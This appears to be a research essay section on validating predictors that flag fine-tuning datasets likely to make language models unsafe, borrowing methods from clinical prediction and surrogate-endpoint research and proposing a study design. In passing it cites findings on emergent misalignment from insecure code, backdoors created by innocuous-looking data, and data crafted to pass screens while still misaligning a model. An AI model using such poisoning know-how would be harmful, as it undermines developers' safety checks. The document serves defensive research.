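A clinical prediction model turns facts about a patient into a probability, such as the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of testing one. Internal validation uses patients from the population the model was developed on. External validation uses patients from another place or a later time, and results are usually worse. When researchers externally tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A dataset predictor has the same problem if it is tested on a mix of openly harmful and ordinary datasets and a developer then uses it to choose between ordinary ones.

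A predictor can also succeed for the wrong reason. One neural network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. Its AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance, when researchers matched patients on age, pain and similar factors, and on hospital details such as scanner model. A dataset predictor could similarly learn to recognize a template or source that happened to be common among the harmful datasets in its test.

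A predictor's calibration tends to worsen before its ranking does. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average forecast was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By 2011 the forecast had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, yet its AUC, which measures ranking, showed no systematic decline. The same could happen to a safety predictor if new models are less affected by bad data than the ones it was fitted on, as the newer Qwen and Gemma models were in the EMERGE experiments. The predictor might still rank datasets correctly but greatly overstate the risk of each one.

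*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers have to justify the number of cases, say whether they registered the study and describe any steps taken to blind the people who judged the outcomes. They also have to report whether accuracy varies between clusters, such as hospitals. For dataset predictors, the clusters would be model families and sources of data. The checklist covers only reporting, so researchers could complete every item for a badly designed study.

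Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because populations and measurements differ between places and change over time. They also point out that acting on forecasts can make them wrong. If doctors treat the patients at highest risk, fewer of them die and the forecasts look too high. A developer who acts on warnings by discarding every flagged dataset never finds out which warnings were right. To find out, the developer would have to train models on a random sample of the flagged datasets and keep those models away from users.

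### Does changing the statistic change the behavior?

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a quick substitute for the outcome that matters. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a famous case in which a surrogate failed. Irregular heartbeats had seemed a sensible surrogate for the risk of death, but in trials published around 1990, drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

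In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, states them as four conditions. In the table, a dataset edit replaces the drug and a dataset statistic replaces the surrogate.

| In a drug trial | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The drug improves the outcome | The edit makes the trained model safer |
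| The drug improves the surrogate | The edit improves the statistic |
| The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | Datasets with worse values produce less safe models |
| After accounting for the surrogate, the drug has no further effect | Datasets with equal values produce equally safe models, however they were edited |

Most studies of dataset statistics test only the third condition. The fourth is the hardest to meet. Suppose a developer halves a dataset's toxicity score by deleting the worst examples, and the attack success rate after training falls from 40% to 30%. Another developer halves the same dataset's score by rewording rude sentences, and the rate stays at 40%. Toxicity fails the fourth condition because the two edited datasets have the same toxicity score but lead to different attack success rates.

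Existing experiments rule out some statistics. The insecure code dataset that misaligned GPT-4o has the same responses as the educational version, which did not misalign it, so any statistic computed only from the responses fails the fourth condition. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, adding clean number lists lowered the average level of suspicious content but created a backdoor, much as the heart drugs improved the surrogate but made the outcome worse.

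A small study can seem to meet the fourth condition because it lacks the power to detect the remaining effect. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives lack of power as a main reason why a single trial is rarely conclusive. A better test is to set a limit in advance, such as two percentage points of ASR, and require the whole confidence interval for the remaining effect to lie within it.

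A statistic needs to meet the fourth condition if developers edit their data until the number looks acceptable. If they use it only as a warning, a correlation that holds on new data is enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also showed that people can build data that passes a screen and still makes a model misaligned.

### How the answers leak into the test

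Data leakage gives a predictor information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe eight types, and their published version (2023) counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in exactly the four that reported complex models beating logistic regression. Reading the papers alone would not have revealed these errors. Correcting them eliminated the complex models' advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

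The same kinds of leakage can affect dataset predictors. Not every case in the table is a mistake, because some of the researchers made narrower claims, but all of them would be mistakes in a study meant to validate a forecast.

| Kind of leakage | Example from dataset predictors |
|---|---|
| Using test outcomes to choose the method | Wang, Zhang and colleagues sometimes took gradients from a different point in training when the first scores didn't consistently predict the loss of safety |
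| Using information that doesn't exist yet | Reddy and colleagues compared code with misaligned answers from a model already trained on that code |
| Related cases in both fitting and test data | Luo and colleagues randomly split altered versions of the same instruction datasets |
| Test cases unlike the real ones | Pandey and colleagues tested openly harmful and ordinary datasets, with no borderline ones |

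Another risk is that a recent language model used as a forecaster may have been trained on papers about emergent misalignment, and so reproduce the published effect of the insecure-code dataset instead of predicting it. A fair test therefore needs datasets whose effects nobody has published.

### What the predictor would have to show

These lessons lead to six requirements. The last column of the table lists the study that comes closest to each one.

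| Requirement | How to test it | Closest so far |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset is the unit of analysis | Count each independent dataset once, however many attacks or questions it is tested with | Hundreds of repeated splits by Chen and colleagues |
| The rule is fixed before anyone sees the outcomes | Publish the formula, cutoff and forecasts before training | Preregistration by Chang and colleagues, though not of a dataset predictor |
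| It works on unseen datasets, families and sizes | Hold out all three together | New models and datasets in Chen and colleagues |
| It beats simple baselines | Compare it with toxicity, length and the starting model's own rate | Past frequencies and starting rates in Chen and colleagues |
| Its probabilities are calibrated | Compare forecast and observed rates on new models | An average gap of 5 points in Chen and colleagues |
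| Changing the statistic changes the behavior | Edit the data and retrain, with a random edit as a control | The gradient filter of Reddy and colleagues |

No single study covers all six. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they fine-tuned only on sets of 1,000 examples, used no preference training and measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions.

Fixing the rule means choosing the jailbreaks, judges and learning rates in advance, as well as the formula. Researchers who can still change these after seeing the results can usually find a combination that favors their predictor.

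Researchers also have to test baselines, because intuition about them can be wrong. In the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, models that misbehaved more before fine-tuning were slightly less likely to show a meaningful increase afterward, the opposite of what one might expect. The starting model's rate of misbehavior had an AUC of only 0.41 as a predictor. For probabilities, a good measure of a predictor's gain is how much lower its Brier score is than the best baseline's. Their full forecaster had a Brier score about a fifth lower than a baseline that always predicted the past rate.

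### How many datasets a study needs

The number of datasets determines how weak a correlation a study can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the 5% significance level, a study needs approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *C*)² + 3, where *C* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a correlation of 0.7, *C* is 0.867, so *n* is (2.80/0.867)² + 3, or about 14. The table also shows how noise and repeated testing raise *n*.

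| True correlation | One statistic, no noise | One statistic, reliability of 0.6 | 13 statistics, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 143 | 149 |

The noise column uses the noise-ceiling formula, which reduces a true correlation of 0.7 to a measured 0.54. The last column is for a study that tests 13 statistics, as Pandey and colleagues did. If the 13 were independent and none were related to safety, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 49%. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 13, so the study needs more datasets.

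Six datasets are far too few to validate a predictor. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.92, but only roughly a one in three chance of detecting one of 0.7. Testing the same datasets with more attacks would hardly help, because the results for each dataset are related. If each dataset has *m* outcomes with a correlation of *s* between them, the equivalent number of independent outcomes is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*s*. With three attacks and a correlation of 0.8, 18 outcomes are equivalent to only about seven independent ones.

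When compute is limited, new datasets are usually a better use of it than repeated runs. With a reliability of 0.6, detecting a true correlation of 0.7 takes about 25 datasets with one training run each. With three runs each, it takes about 18 datasets but 54 runs in total.

Detecting a correlation is also much easier than measuring its strength precisely. If a study of 14 datasets found a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.90, so the predictor could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent.

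Checking calibration takes still more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated small studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a forecast below 5%, the observed rate ranged from about 0% to 30% between studies. They cite rules of thumb of at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without it for estimating the AUC, and at least 200 of each for drawing a calibration curve. However, they recommend calculating the number needed for each study. If 22% of outcomes are harmful, getting 200 harmful ones would require about 900 outcomes in total, and more if many share a dataset.

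### Most alarms can be false

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 datasets and 5% of them, or 50, would make the model unsafe. A screen with 80% sensitivity catches 40 of these and misses 10. With 90% specificity, it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless datasets, so 40 of the 135 flagged datasets, or 30%, are actually unsafe. To raise that share to half, the screen would need a specificity of about 96%.

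The screen would look much better in a balanced test. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless datasets, it would raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers often include many harmful datasets to get enough cases, which is reasonable if they correct the probabilities afterwards. For example, if a model fitted on a balanced set predicts an 80% chance of harm, the odds are 4 to 1. If only 5% of real datasets are harmful, the corrected odds are 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%.

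Even with these errors, the screen is informative. Only 10 of the 865 datasets that pass (1.2%) are harmful, compared with 5% before screening. The flagged datasets need further checking, most directly with a trial run.

### When a trial run is better

In a trial run, a developer fine-tunes a small model, or trains on a sample of the data, and then tests the result. This measures the behavior itself, so it can reveal traits that leave no visible sign in the text. A forecast is worth using only if it saves enough trial runs to outweigh the harm from the datasets it misses.

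The table continues the example. It assumes that a trial run always gives the right answer, that a forecast costs nothing, and that each missed dataset costs as much as *M* trial runs.

| Strategy | Trial runs | Harmful datasets missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every dataset | 0 | 50 | 50*M* |
| Do trial runs on flagged datasets | 135 | 10 | 135 + 10*M* |
| Do trial runs on every dataset | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

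Screening costs the least when *M* is between about 3.4 and 86.5. Above that range, doing a trial run on every dataset costs the least. If trial runs also miss a tenth of the harmful datasets, the upper limit rises only to about 96.

Large training runs quickly exceed this limit. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and the amount of text, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million examples takes about 1,000 times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 similar ones. If a missed dataset means repeating the large run, *M* is 1,000, and with the same number of false alarms the screen would need a sensitivity above 98% to be worth using. *M* would be even higher if the resulting model harmed users. Forecasts are more useful when a developer is choosing between many possible datasets, or hasn't yet paid people to write the data.

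Trial runs can also mislead. A small model may not react like a large one, and testing a sample, or testing the new data separately, can miss an effect that appears only in the final mixture. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a majority vote among up to 12 other models trained on the same data was less accurate than the full forecaster. Nobody has compared a safety forecast with a short trial of the same model, but in *TuneAhead*, such a trial cut the typical error in predicting exam scores by more than half.

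### A study that could test a predictor

A convincing study would start with 140 datasets from different sources, 40 for fitting the predictor and 100 for testing it. Half the test datasets would be ordinary ones that a developer might consider using. The other half would have a wide range of suspected faults, including some that are hard to see, and at least ten would be mixtures of clean and faulty data. The researchers would fit the predictor on four models from two families and test it on four models from two other families, including one with at least 70 billion parameters.

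| Part of the study | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Fitting: 40 datasets × 4 models | 160 |
| Main test: 100 new datasets × 4 new models | 400 |
| Repeats with a second seed: 30 test datasets × 4 models | 120 |
| Edited data: 30 test datasets × 3 versions × 4 models | 360 |
| Trial runs: 100 test datasets × 1 small model | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,140** |

All runs on a given model would use the same recipe. The researchers would test every fine-tuned model for eight behaviors, including compliance with harmful requests and deception in open-ended conversation, and check that it had learned its task. The fitting runs would provide 1,280 outcomes. That should be enough for a simple predictor, since the forecaster of Chen and colleagues stopped improving after about 1,000. The researchers should leave two of the eight behaviors out of the fitting to test whether the predictor can predict kinds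 of failure it was not fitted on.

Before the main test, the researchers would publish a probability and an expected size for every change in behavior, and each baseline's forecasts. A harmful result could mean a rise of at least five percentage points, so that tiny changes don't count even if they're statistically significant. The people or models judging the answers wouldn't know the forecasts. If a quarter of the 400 main runs were harmful for a given behavior, the study would have 100 harmful and 300 harmless outcomes. That meets the lower rule of thumb, but the outcomes are related, so the confidence intervals would have to come from resampling whole datasets.

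A reasonable pass mark would be a Brier score at least 20% lower than the best baseline's, with the confidence interval for the improvement entirely above zero. The predictor should also work among the 50 ordinary datasets alone, which are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.39.

The researchers would make three edited versions of each dataset. The first would remove the 20% of examples with the worst scores on the statistic, and the second would remove a random 20%. The third would reword examples until the statistic improved as much as it did in the first. If the statistic captures the cause, the first and third versions should improve safety by similar amounts, and by more than the second. Thirty datasets are enough to detect an average difference of about half a standard deviation.

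The researchers would predict the outcomes of the main test from the results of the small trial runs alone, then from those results and the forecast together, to see whether the forecast improves the predictions.

Wang, Xu and colleagues timed a LoRA run at 42 minutes of GPU time. At that rate, 1,140 runs would take about 800 GPU-hours, although the largest models and the safety tests would probably make the total several times larger.
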